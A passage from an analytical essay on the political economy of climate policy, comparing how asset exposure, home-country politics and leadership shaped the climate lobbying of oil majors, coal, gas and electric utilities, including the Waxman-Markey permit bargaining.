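Colgan and colleagues build a wider theory on the same idea by dividing assets into two kinds. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, cause warming. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry regions, are damaged by it. Many owners have some of both, and their politics depend on which kind they own more of and how cheaply they can exchange one for the other.

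On this theory, climate politics is a contest over which assets keep their value. Emission cuts protect a beach house but reduce the value of an oil field. Valuable assets also bring political power, so each policy affects the next contest. A carbon limit that shrinks oil companies leaves them less money to spend on opposing a stricter one.

Companies can also change sides, which Colgan and colleagues call flipping. A company flips when its mix of assets changes, or when its managers come to expect one kind of asset to lose value. Some carmakers that once resisted climate policy began to support it as they invested in electric vehicles. A company may also support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

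In this theory, politics is "existential" when an asset is of central importance to its owner and the owner could lose it completely. For DuPont, CFCs met only the second condition, since governments might ban them entirely but they were a minor part of its business. For a coal company, a phase-out of coal meets both. This distinction explains the contrast between the industries better than the number of companies in each.

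The theory also conflicts with the usual view of climate change as a free-rider problem among countries. Saudi Arabia tried to undermine an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would welcome emissions cuts by other countries, but Saudi Arabia had reason to oppose cuts anywhere because it sells oil to the rest of the world. Olson's argument about companies still applies, since owners on either side have to organize before they can lobby.

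Green developed this approach in a 2025 book, *Existential Politics*. According to Champatsingh's (2025) summary for the University of Toronto, the book argues that governments have focused too much on measuring and trading emissions and too little on the conflict over who owns what. Owners of fossil assets could lose trillions, while owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker. Green wants governments to use tax, finance and trade rules to increase the number of green asset owners and limit the power of fossil asset owners.

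### Vulnerable owners and emission cuts

The theory is weakest in predicting that people with vulnerable property will organize to cut emissions. Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, saw little evidence that they had. The Netherlands is very exposed to flooding but has not led the world on climate policy. The Maldives has campaigned hard at the UN, yet its emissions rose from 0.77 to 3.04 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person between 1990 and 2016 as it expanded tourism. Insurers, who pay for storm damage, have also supported emission cuts less consistently than environmentalists once hoped.

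Paterson argues that timing makes this likely to continue. Emissions take at least a decade to have their full effect, and replacing energy systems takes many more years. Even with a crash program, Britain would need at least a decade to replace gas heating in about 25 million homes. By the time owners of coastal houses fear losing everything, it may be too late for emission cuts to save them. Paterson expects owners of "climate saving assets", such as renewable energy and public transport, to oppose fossil fuel companies more strongly than coastal owners will, since they profit from the transition as it happens.

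van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026), in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation*, tested the expectation on Dutch housing. They chose a country where they thought a coalition of vulnerable owners was most likely to appear, because Dutch homeowners borrow heavily and a fall in house prices would also affect banks. They estimated each group's assets, debts and likely climate damage, and then compared these interests with the policies the groups supported.

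Researchers found no identifiable coalition of vulnerable owners for cutting emissions, and concluded that asset owners act to protect their assets rather than the planet. The homeowners' association opposed labels that would tell buyers about a house's climate risks, because a bad label could lower the house's price. Banks wanted the labels to judge their loans. But homeowners and banks did form a coalition with insurers, institutional investors and housing associations to seek subsidies for repairing damaged foundations, after a government advisory council proposed that the state invest €12 billion by 2035.

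A partial reply is that the Dutch case seems to be a weak test of the theory, which predicts the fiercest politics when owners could lose everything. The paper's own figures put Dutch owner-occupiers' housing wealth, net of mortgages, at about €1.35 trillion and climate damage by 2050 at €22 billion to €55 billion, or about 2 to 4 percent of that wealth, assuming no major sea-level rise before then. A few households would suffer far more, but most owners would face an ordinary repair bill.

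Colgan and colleagues also allowed that vulnerable owners might seek protection or compensation instead of emission cuts, and they give some examples of these owners mobilizing. Investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the leaders of large economies in 2017 to support the Paris Agreement. In 2018, associations of California crab fishermen sued 30 fossil fuel companies over damage to fisheries. But signing a letter requires very little of an investor, and the fishermen were asking for money, which fits the Dutch pattern.

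Owners of vulnerable assets might not lobby for emission cuts even if they stood to lose more, because doing so can be a poor use of their money. A national emission cut reduces warming only slightly and spreads the benefit around the world, whereas a homeowner who campaigns for a sea wall gets the whole benefit if the government builds it. An oil company also benefits directly when it blocks a domestic rule, because this protects its domestic business.

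### Where exposure fails to predict a position

Neither Colgan and colleagues nor these critics test statistically whether companies with more at risk lobby harder. Such a test would need to separate exposure from size, because a larger company has both more to lose and more money to spend on politics. A researcher could compare oil companies of similar size, some of whose fields are more expensive to operate. Those with expensive fields would lose more if climate policy lowered the oil price, so they should lobby harder against it. The test would also need evidence of which side each company took, because spending totals don't distinguish support from opposition.

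Countries with more assets at risk do not always obstruct climate policy more. Semieniuk and Holden estimate that the United States and Russia each had about $300 billion of stranded oil and gas within their borders. Saudi Arabia had less than $50 billion, because its oil is cheap to produce and it could take a larger share of a shrinking market. Yet Saudi Arabia is the standard example of a country that obstructs climate policy. The estimates' 15-year horizon may explain some of this, since the Saudi government also cares about what its reserves will earn after 2036 and has few other sources of income as large.

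Norway has been fairly favorable to climate policy, even though its potential losses are among the highest relative to the size of its economy. To explain this, Colgan and colleagues point to Norwegian culture and to the country putting its oil earnings into a large investment fund, which holds assets that are easier to sell. The fund makes the country as a whole less dependent on oil, but it doesn't protect the value of oil still in the ground.

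Assets also do not explain some differences between companies in the same business. In 1997, BP and Exxon both depended on oil and gas, but BP's chief executive called for action on climate change while Exxon was campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol.

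## Why European and American oil companies took different paths

BP, Shell, Exxon and Chevron sold the same products in the same world market, and owned oil fields and refineries that a strict climate policy would have made less valuable. *Climate change and the oil industry* (Skjærseth and Skodvin, 2003) points out that such companies should all respond to climate policy in the same way. In the early 1990s, every major oil company opposed binding targets. Ten years later, BP and Shell supported the Kyoto Protocol, while ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon bought Mobil in 1999, had not changed its position.

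### What BP and Shell promised

In the *Climate Change Speech* (Browne, 1997), BP's chief executive broke with the rest of the industry, but he did not propose selling less oil. He promised to control BP's own emissions, pay for more research, support forest conservation in Bolivia and expand the company's solar business, which already had 10 percent of the world market. BP hoped to reach $1 billion in solar sales within a decade. But Browne called drastic restrictions on carbon "surely wrong", and said of alternative energy: "That is not instead of oil and gas. It is additional." He expected world oil demand to grow from almost 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million in ten years, which he said would be very profitable for efficient companies.

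Browne also gave figures that show how little BP's promise about its own emissions could achieve. BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and burning its products brought the total to about 95 million. Cutting operating emissions by a tenth would reduce the total by less than 1 percent, and a small increase in sales would cancel that out.

Other oil companies still treated the speech as a betrayal. "He's out of the church," one industry figure told the Los Angeles Times for *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*. Browne recalled in *A fractured future* (2013) that other chief executives asked whether he had lost the plot, while some environmental groups accused BP of greenwashing, or making itself look greener than it was. Another group, Environmental Defense, worked with BP on emissions trading and later praised the company in *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut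 Greenhouse Gases* for meeting its first emissions target eight years early.

Shell changed its position later and more abruptly. In July 1996 it joined more than a hundred other companies in a letter urging President Clinton to reject all three draft climate treaties under discussion. BP was the only major international oil company that did not sign. By September 1998 Shell supported Kyoto and had promised to cut its emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2002. It had also set up a renewables division, with plans to invest more than $500 million over five years. It finished selling its coal business in 2000. Shell also began to include a possible future carbon price when evaluating projects that would emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

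ExxonMobil set no target for its own emissions and had no immediate plans to invest in renewable energy. It did save energy, and reported that its refineries and chemical plants had become 37 percent more efficient over 25 years. Skjærseth and Skodvin do not count this as a climate strategy, because saving fuel was worthwhile for the company anyway.

### The four companies by 2020

The gap between the European and American companies was still there two decades later. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, promised and did from 2009 to 2020. They counted how often 39 climate and energy keywords appeared in annual reports, and examined spending, earnings, production and reserves. They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. On each indicator,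 a company got +1 for a step toward clean energy, −1 for a step that contradicted it and 0 if its reports showed neither.

| | BP | Shell | ExxonMobil | Chevron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the industry's main climate initiative | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plans to produce or explore less | Lower output, announced in 2020 | No new exploration after 2025 | None | None |
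| Clean energy as a share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Over 2% | 1.33% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Oil and gas output over the period | Rose | Rose | Fell | Rose |

The companies differed most in what they said. BP's 2020 annual report used the word "climate" 171 times, while Chevron's reports used it 45 times in all 12 years combined. The two American companies scored zero or below on actions in every year. BP and Shell scored better, but they pledged much more than they did. BP promised in its 2019 report to shift investment away from oil and gas, but added 58,000 square kilometers of new exploration area that same year. Shell said it would invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed its investment only for 2020, when it was $0.9 billion.

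ExxonMobil argued that production cuts by one company would only shift output to another. Yet it was the only one of the four whose output consistently fell, from 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2011 to under 3.8 million in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the market. A company's output over a few years is therefore a poor guide to its climate policy.

The scoring gives a sentence acknowledging climate science the same weight as a plan to change the whole business, and a company that continues a policy without mentioning it gets a zero. The spending figures come from outside sources because the companies did not publish consistent ones. These weaknesses could change the size of the gap, but the American companies spent so much less on clean energy that they would probably still rank behind the European ones.

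### Politics at home

One explanation is that companies take their politics partly from the country where they are based. In an earlier article, also called *Climate Change and the Oil Industry* (2001), Skjærseth and Skodvin compared Shell with ExxonMobil and found that the politics of their home countries were a major source of the difference between them. European governments wanted binding targets in the 1990s, and a company that fought those targets risked its relations with officials whose cooperation it needed on other matters. In the United States, the Senate's Byrd-Hagel vote meant that Exxon could oppose Kyoto without putting itself at odds with most politicians.

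The split within Shell over Kyoto partly supports this explanation, because the European parent and its American subsidiary had the same owners but faced different political conditions. Norway's Statoil, then fully owned by the state, also accepted climate science and supported Kyoto. Yet it invested little in renewables, and one of its directors reportedly said in 1998 that "renewable energy is not our business". Home politics seems to have influenced Statoil's position on the treaty more than its investments.

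Nationality explains other cases less well. Texaco was American, but according to *Winds of change*, an article by Kolk and Levy, it had begun to move in the same direction as BP and Shell, which left ExxonMobil as the only one of the four companies studied that strongly opposed a climate treaty. Texaco merged with Chevron in 2001, so nobody can know how far it would have gone. A later study of ten companies found that European firms generally opposed climate policy less, but that Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol were exceptions.

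### Managers and company history

Kolk and Levy place more weight on the companies themselves. They cite past profits and locations, managers' views of future markets, how centralized each company was, and whether it employed climate scientists.

Experience with alternative energy could easily have affected managers' expectations. BP was already one of the larger solar manufacturers, and Browne thought solar could compete in supplying peak electricity demand within ten years. Exxon had decided years earlier to concentrate on oil, gas and chemicals because it considered renewables too limited and too expensive. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in 1996 that oil-based fuels were "plentiful, affordable, clean and getting cleaner all the time", which implied that preparing for a world with less oil would waste shareholders' money.

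Exxon's scientists had forecast warming accurately, but employing them did not make the company more willing to accept controls. Having its own experts may make a company more confident about disputing an outside consensus that a company without them would have more reason to accept. This is only a possible explanation, and four companies are too few to test it.

Company structure affected at least how a new policy spread within a company. Before the Mobil merger, Exxon's headquarters had to approve every investment above $1 million. Shell left most decisions to about a hundred local companies until it began to centralize in 1995. This decentralization helps explain how Shell's American subsidiary could hold a different view from its parent for so long, but company structure doesn't explain which view headquarters would take.

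### Reserves, refineries and business mix

An early test gave little support to the obvious alternative explanation, that the companies differed in their assets. In *Beauty and the Beast?*, Rowlands (2000) compared BP and Exxon and concluded that their interests, management structures and nationalities all seemed to matter to some degree. Rowlands examined three business differences: the companies' mix of fossil fuels, their share of operations in developing countries that Kyoto did not bind, and their renewable energy activities. According to Skjærseth and Skodvin, these did not explain enough.

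Shell's sale of its coal business shows how hard it is to tell causes from effects. A company without coal has less to lose from a carbon limit, so selling its mines could make it more willing to accept one. But Shell announced its new position on climate policy before it decided to sell, and presented the sale as part of its climate strategy. Skjærseth and Skodvin therefore treat the sale as a result of the new position. Both happened in 1997, though, and managers may have been discussing the sale before they announced the new position.

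Refineries provide better evidence that a company's assets influenced its path. *Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden and colleagues, 2021) found that oil companies with smaller refining businesses had made more progress toward cutting carbon. A refinery is hard to use for anything else, so its owner loses more when people switch to electric cars. Managers who run refineries can also resist change from inside the company.

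### What accounts for the timing

Politics in Europe explains when BP and Shell changed better than their assets do, because their oil reserves and refineries were much the same in 1998 as in 1995. European governments were preparing to accept binding targets in these years, and the IPCC's 1995 finding of a human influence on the climate made opposition harder to defend. But both companies faced this pressure, so it does not explain why BP broke with the industry while Shell was still signing letters against the treaty.

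Leadership and recent company history best explain that gap. Browne had been chief executive for only about two years when he spoke at Stanford. Shell was reorganizing after a Greenpeace campaign and a consumer boycott in 1995 had forced it to abandon its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Its managers had learned that following the law would not necessarily protect the company from European public opinion. Exxon had no comparable experience in Europe, and its home government was not about to impose binding limits.

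Politics may also help explain why the gap later widened. BP and Shell's pledges increased sharply after 2016, and the companies moved furthest apart after 2018. Li and colleagues suggest that stricter European climate policy and the weakening of American regulation under President Trump contributed, though they did not test this. Leadership may have affected the timing again, since BP's most ambitious plan came in 2020, soon after Bernard Looney became chief executive.

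### Changing the business or hedging

Green and colleagues studied the ten largest investor-owned oil companies from 2004 to 2019, more companies than the other studies covered, and separated political from business behavior. To measure political behavior, they coded what executives said on calls with investors about subjects such as carbon pricing, national laws and international agreements. The 1,747 calls contained 16.1 million words, according to The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Oil companies aren't cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*. The researchers chose these calls because companies can face legal and financial penalties for misleading investors, which makes empty promises riskier there than in an advertisement.

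They compared these statements with six measures of the companies' operations: emissions, gas flaring, energy efficiency, the balance of oil and gas, commitments to future production, and low-carbon investment deals. The companies became less hostile to climate policy between 2010 and 2018, but a company's political position did not reliably predict how it ran its business. None of the ten was moving away from fossil fuels. The most ambitious, such as Shell and Norway's Equinor (formerly Statoil), were hedging by making small investments in clean energy in case governments or shareholders later demanded more.

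Paasha Mahdavi, one of the researchers, said in UC Santa Barbara's *'A Drop in the Bucket'* that even the most ambitious companies spent less than 0.1 percent of their revenue on renewables and other low-carbon work. BP's figure in the table above, over 2 percent, is higher partly because it is a share of capital spending. If an oil company takes in $300 billion a year and invests $20 billion, 2 percent of its investment is $400 million, or about 0.13 percent of its revenue. The remaining difference could easily come from the years covered and what each study counted.

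Companies also made more progress if they faced stricter environmental regulation where they were based or sold their products, or if they belonged to more industry coalitions. These results support the political explanation, but ten companies are limited evidence, however many calls they held. Most of the companies under stricter rules were European, so it is hard to statistically separate the effect of regulation from that of other things European companies share, such as their investors' expectations.

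A hedge is also easy to reverse. A company that has put 2 percent of its capital into wind and solar can sell them and continue as before, but it would lose a great deal by going back if it had rebuilt its business around clean energy. BP had already reversed a hedge once, when it announced in 2011 that it would leave the solar business Browne had promised to expand.

### The return to oil and gas

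In August 2020 BP planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to about 25 percent in February 2023 and abandoned it in a "reset" announced in February 2025. The new plan was to produce 2.3 million to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030, about as much as in 2024. BP would invest about $10 billion a year in oil and gas through 2027. It would invest $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year in its low-carbon and other "transition" businesses, over $5 billion a year less than it had previously planned.

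Shell's retreat was smaller, partly because it had promised less. In 2021 it had expected its oil output to fall by 1 to 2 percent a year, but in June 2023 it said it would hold output steady until 2030. In March 2024 it weakened its 2030 target for cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sold, from 20 percent to a range of 15 to 20 percent. It also dropped its target of a 45 percent cut by 2035, though it kept its goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. A year later it planned to increase combined oil and gas production by 1 percent a year to 2030, with total capital spending of $20 billion to $22 billion a year.

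The companies' language had begun to change before these targets did. After 2020, BP, Exxon, Shell and TotalEnergies wrote more often about renewables' costs and dependence on the weather, according to an analysis of their annual reports for 2016 to 2022. Jennie Stephens, a co-author of *Renewable energy discourses of fossil fuel companies* (Desai, Si and colleagues, 2026), described the analysis in Truthdig's *Big Oil Has Moved On From Greenwashing*.

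BP's earlier plans seem to have been more than presentation, at least from 2020 on. Before then, BP spent so little on them that presentation explains them fairly well. But BP later reported that its transition businesses had grown from about 3 percent of its capital spending in 2019 to about 30 percent in 2022. That category was broad and included convenience stores, but BP had still put billions of dollars into biogas, electric car charging and offshore wind, which it would have had little reason to do if it were interested only in its image.

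Higher oil prices explain the first retreat better than they explain the reset. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed oil to around $100 a barrel in 2022, and BP and Shell reported record profits. Gregory Trencher, who co-wrote the comparison of the four majors, told Gas Outlook that windfall profits would give the companies an incentive to delay leaving fossil fuels. But by February 2025 oil had fallen to around $75. By then BP's shares had done much worse than those of its American competitors, and Elliott Management, an investment fund known for demanding changes at companies, had bought a large stake in BP. Higher interest rates and construction costs had also made offshore wind less profitable.

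These explanations overlap with asset exposure, because the value of an oil field depends on the price its owner expects. In 2020, the pandemic had caused oil demand to collapse, and BP was suggesting that demand might already have peaked. Its fields were worth less, so giving some of them up seemed cheap. When prices recovered, the same plan became much more expensive. BP had made ambitious promises despite its exposure, but most of its business was still in oil and gas, so it had a strong reason to change its mind once investors lost patience.

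The retreat in spending does not by itself show that BP and Shell have adopted ExxonMobil's politics, since the earlier research found that spending and politics did not reliably go together. Researchers could check by coding investor calls after 2019 in the same way. If BP and Shell have become as hostile to climate rules as the American companies, the transatlantic difference depended heavily on conditions that favored clean energy investment. If they still oppose those rules less while producing more oil, home-country politics probably has a lasting influence on their lobbying, but much less on what they sell.

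## Where coal, oil, gas and electricity companies part ways

BP and Exxon disagreed about climate policy even though they sold the same products. Coal, gas and electricity companies have a simpler reason to disagree, because a limit on carbon can move customers from one to another. The Global Climate Coalition, which drew nearly half its members from utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries, avoided this disagreement by opposing every binding limit. That became harder once Congress began writing its own limit.

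### How one price affects each fuel

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide released. A government can set the price directly with a tax, or it can use cap and trade, issuing a fixed number of emission permits that companies can buy and sell.

A carbon price hurts coal companies most. Burning a ton of Wyoming coal releases about 1.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly $42 to a product that has recently sold for about $15 at the mine. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms, so the same carbon price adds 22 cents. Most drivers would pay the extra, but a power company can often switch from coal to another fuel.

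That something is usually gas. In 2023 the average American coal plant released 2.31 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the average gas plant released 0.96 pounds, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?* That is about 1.05 and 0.44 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). A typical American home uses slightly less than one MWh a month.

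Coal plants emit more carbon dioxide than gas plants per unit of electricity for two reasons, which the agency explains in *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts from coal* (2021). Coal releases 1.8 times as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same heat, and coal plants need almost 1.4 times as much heat to make the same electricity. Multiplied together, these figures give coal plants about 2.4 times the emissions of gas plants for the same electricity.

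A price of $25 per tonne therefore adds about $26 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and $11 to one from gas. The table adds these charges to invented costs for three kinds of plant.

| Invented example: cost per MWh | No carbon price | $25 per tonne | $100 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $25 | $51 | $130 |
| Gas | $35 | $46 | $79 |
| Reliable carbon-free supply | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Cheapest | Coal | Gas | Carbon-free |

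Gas becomes cheaper than coal when the carbon price exceeds the extra cost of gas divided by the emissions it saves, here $10 ÷ 0.61, or about $16 per tonne. It becomes more expensive than carbon-free supply when its carbon charge exceeds its cost advantage, at $25 ÷ 0.44, or about $57 per tonne. A gas producer in this market should therefore want a carbon price between $16 and $57 and oppose one of $100.

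That range depends heavily on fuel costs. Between 2005 and 2019, as shale drilling made American gas cheap, coal's share of US electricity fell from 50 to 23 percent and gas's share rose from 19 to 38 percent, without a national carbon price. Once gas can outcompete coal without help, gas producers gain fewer customers from a carbon price, and the risk that it will later rise matters more to them. A price that also covered methane leaking from wells and pipelines would further reduce gas's advantage.

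### Utilities that can live with a carbon price

Electric utilities burn most of the coal, but a carbon price doesn't necessarily hurt them as much as it hurts coal mines. In many states a public commission sets a utility's rates to cover its approved costs plus a profit. If the commission allows it, customers pay the extra $26 per MWh. Utilities still face some risk, because commissions can refuse to pass on the cost and large industrial customers can leave.

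Owners of nuclear plants can profit from a carbon price. In a competitive wholesale market, every plant receives the same price in a given hour, usually set by the most expensive plant needed. If that is a gas plant, a $25 carbon price raises the electricity price by about $11 per MWh for every plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would earn an extra $87 million a year and owe nothing for carbon. Exelon, then the largest American nuclear operator, backed climate legislation in 2009 and quit the US Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to it.

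Regulated utilities can also profit from replacing old plants, because they earn a return on the money they have invested. If a commission allows a 10 percent return and shareholders have $50 million left in an old coal plant, the plant earns them $5 million a year. A replacement with $750 million of shareholders' money in it would earn $75 million. A rule that closes the old plant could therefore raise the utility's profits, provided the commission approves the new plant and lets the utility recover its remaining investment in the old one. But the incentive is to build new plants of any kind, including gas plants as well as wind farms.

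These differences between utilities show in their lobbying. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) rated only four of the 25 largest investor-owned utilities as broadly supportive of strong climate policy, ten as mixed and 11 as obstructive. The four were Exelon, which had owned nuclear plants until it spun them off that February, Public Service Enterprise Group, which also owned nuclear plants, and two Californian companies.

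Utilities also seem unusually good at getting what they want. *Who Pays for Environmental Policy?* examined state climate and renewable energy policies using documents and 111 interviews. It found that businesses disagreed about how to design the policies, and that investor-owned utilities got their way in every case. A legislature that wants a climate law therefore has good reason to reach an agreement with these utilities first.

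### Enron and the gas producers

Enron saw early that it could profit from limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It owned pipelines, was the largest gas trader in North America, and also expected to make money trading emission permits. In a memo from the Kyoto conference in December 1997, Enron official John Palmisano predicted that the treaty would help the company's business more than almost any other regulatory change except the restructuring of energy markets. Enron collapsed four years later, but its reasons for expecting to profit from the treaty did not depend on its fraudulent accounts.

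Other gas companies also tried to gain at coal's expense. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, accepted more than $25 million for its campaign against coal plants, mostly from people connected with the gas producer Chesapeake Energy. The group then stopped taking the money and in 2012 began a campaign against gas. Its goals went well beyond the moderate limit that suited gas producers.

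### The US Climate Action Partnership

In January 2007, ten companies and four environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to ask Congress for a mandatory limit on greenhouse gases. The companies included BP, DuPont, General Electric and Duke Energy, one of the country's largest coal users. ConocoPhillips and Shell joined later.

Duke's membership makes sense if it expected a limit on emissions anyway. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA might regulate them even if Congress did nothing. Duke, which also owned nuclear plants, could hope to get better terms by helping to write the law. DuPont had reasoned in much the same way about CFCs in 1986.

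Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, describes the 2009 bill by Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey as modeled directly on USCAP's draft. The bill would have used cap and trade to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. Entergy, a Louisiana utility with a large nuclear fleet, did not belong to USCAP but called the proposal "a major step forward" and lobbied for it. ExxonMobil opposed the bill while BP promoted it, one of several divisions within a single industry that Kennard considers typical of climate policy.

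### Paying utilities with permits

Free permits kept utilities in the coalition. Permits have a market price, so giving them to a company is much like giving it money. The bill initially reserved about 35 percent of permits for the electricity sector, mostly for the local companies that deliver power. Those companies had to use the value to help their customers, which would hold down bills and spare the companies a fight with their state commissions. The free permits were to be phased out between 2026 and 2030.

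Utilities first had to agree on how to divide the permits. Coal-heavy companies wanted them allocated in proportion to past emissions, while companies with cleaner plants wanted them allocated in proportion to electricity sold. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), settled on allocating half the permits by each measure, and the bill adopted this formula. The table shows the effect on two invented utilities that share 8 million permits, each covering one tonne of emissions.

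| Invented example | Coal-heavy utility | Carbon-free utility |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold | 10 million MWh | 10 million MWh |
| Emissions | 10 million tonnes | None |
| Permits if divided by emissions | 8 million | None |
| Permits if divided by sales | 4 million | 4 million |
| Permits under the compromise | 6 million | 2 million |

At $15 per permit, the coal-heavy utility spends $60 million on the 4 million permits it still lacks, compared with $90 million if sales alone had decided the division. The carbon-free utility has $30 million worth of permits to sell for its customers' benefit. Neither gets its first choice, but both get enough to stay in the coalition. Dividing the permits differently doesn't change the cap on total emissions, so Congress could win support this way without weakening the limit, though it gave up money it could have spent on something else.

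Oil companies got a worse deal. Refiners would have needed permits for the carbon in the fuel they sold, but the bill gave them only about 2 percent of all permits for free. In the summer of 2009, API organized rallies against the bill, even though its members BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips belonged to USCAP. Coal producers had even less to gain, since helping utilities with their costs would not make them buy more coal.

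### Why the bill failed

The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats voting against it. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate, where opponents could block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators voted to proceed.

The party balance and the economy probably hurt the Senate climate bill more than any company did. Unemployment was around 10 percent, and Democrats from coal and manufacturing states worried about energy prices. The Obama administration put health care first. Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, and the main Republican negotiator, Lindsey Graham, withdrew from talks on the bill in April. The oil spill from BP's Deepwater Horizon rig that month made it harder to win votes by offering more offshore drilling. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July.

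The business coalition also lost members in February 2010, when BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP. ConocoPhillips complained that the legislation treated refiners unfairly and ignored what natural gas could contribute. Permits had satisfied utilities, but Congress had a limited number to give, so each share it promised to one sector left less for the others.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the partnership's whole approach was at fault, because it bargained with executives and neglected to build public support while Republican voters were turning against climate policy. Her criticism seems right about the Senate, because even a utility that lobbies for a bill may be unable to protect a senator from angry voters. It is less clear that a popular campaign could have succeeded during a recession.

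Lobbying still mattered, according to a 2019 estimate by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode. They used share price movements to work out which companies investors expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with how much the companies lobbied. They concluded that lobbying by both sides together reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because the expected losers lobbied more effectively than the expected winners. The exact figure depends on their model, since nobody can observe a bill's true chance of passing.

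### Who lobbied, and how

One possible reason the utilities that stood to lose from climate legislation did better than those that stood to gain is that they shared a goal. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, matched lobbying reports on all the major climate bills of 2009 and 2010 to the fuels that every US electric utility used. Expected winners, which used gas or renewable energy, were much more likely to lobby individually than expected losers, which used coal. The winners asked for specific provisions that would benefit them. The losers worked mainly through trade associations and committees to stop legislation altogether.

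This is nearly the reverse of what a simple reading of Olson would predict. The losers had the harder collective action problem because they would all benefit from defeating a bill, but they evidently solved it with organizations they already had. Each winner could lobby for its own permits or subsidies, but there was no guarantee that anyone would fund the less rewarding work of getting the bill passed.

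The finding also means that counting companies' own lobbying reports would make utilities look more favorable to climate policy than they were. *The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimated that more than $2 billion was spent lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016, and found that fossil fuel companies, transportation companies and utilities spent far more than environmental organizations. Some of that money came from companies such as Exelon that wanted a climate law, so total spending is also an unreliable measure of opposition.

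Coalitions can help companies manage such disagreements. Christian Downie's 2019 book on business in the US energy sector, which Brulle cites in his history of the Global Climate Coalition, describes a coalition as a "command center" where members pool resources, share information and mediate their conflicts. On this view, members may have to negotiate a common position. In 2009, USCAP negotiated compromises between sectors, and EEI did so within the electricity sector. These compromises lasted only while members thought a law was likely and their share of it was fair.

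### Opposition from companies that emit little

In 2009, coal had allies beyond the large emitters. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2020), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, identified more than 80 public coalitions on US climate policy, with over 13,000 members. Twenty-seven of the coalitions opposed climate action, and most of their members did no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity.

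Cory and colleagues explain this by what companies buy and sell. Companies that bought from heavy emitters were much more likely to join an opposing coalition than those that did not, and so were companies that sold to heavy emitters. In one of their examples, aluminum smelting uses so much electricity that a carbon price could raise the metal's cost, which would hurt companies that buy aluminum. If smelters then produced less, the mines that supply their ore would lose sales.

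The burden of a carbon price shrinks quickly along the supply chain, as a rough calculation for aluminum shows. Smelting a tonne takes about 14 MWh. If that electricity comes from coal, a $25 carbon price adds around $370 per tonne, a serious problem for a smelter selling at, say, $2,500. A tonne makes roughly 70,000 drink cans, so the extra cost is about half a cent per can.

A can maker has some reason to object, but probably not enough to pay for a campaign. It may still join a coalition that runs one, since joining can cost very little. The number of members is therefore a better measure of how widely opposition spread than of how strongly each company felt. A broad coalition is still useful in Congress, because with members in most districts it can reach representatives who have never had a coal mine or a refinery to protect.

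The supply-chain findings also point to a weakness in buying off utilities with permits. Compensation for direct emitters may never reach their suppliers and customers, who can keep opposing the law. Waxman-Markey's drafters partly anticipated this by directing permits to electricity customers and to manufacturers facing foreign competition, but they could not compensate everyone.

### When the sectors reunite

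Divisions among these industries weaken their opposition when a policy would leave some sectors clearly better off and those sectors believe it will pass. A moderate carbon price can benefit gas producers and owners of nuclear plants in this way. Coal became more isolated after 2009, as cheap gas took its customers and climate rules advanced. *Coal's Lonely Lobbyists* (Smyth 2016), an advocacy group's report, documented companies leaving the main coal associations. American Electric Power stayed in one of them but said it did not "agree with or share every position". The National Mining Association (2018) applauded the first Trump administration's proposal to repeal the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limit on emissions from existing power plants, and called the Obama rule "agenda-driven regulation".

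Sectors are more likely to reunite when a rule threatens them all at once, as a $100 carbon price does to coal and gas in the invented market. The Biden administration's 2024 power plant standards came close to doing so. They would have required coal plants that stayed open long term to capture most of their carbon and store it underground. New gas plants would have had to capture 90 percent by 2032 or run at less than 40 percent of capacity. The gas industry could no longer gain much from limits on coal, because the rule also made new gas plants expensive.

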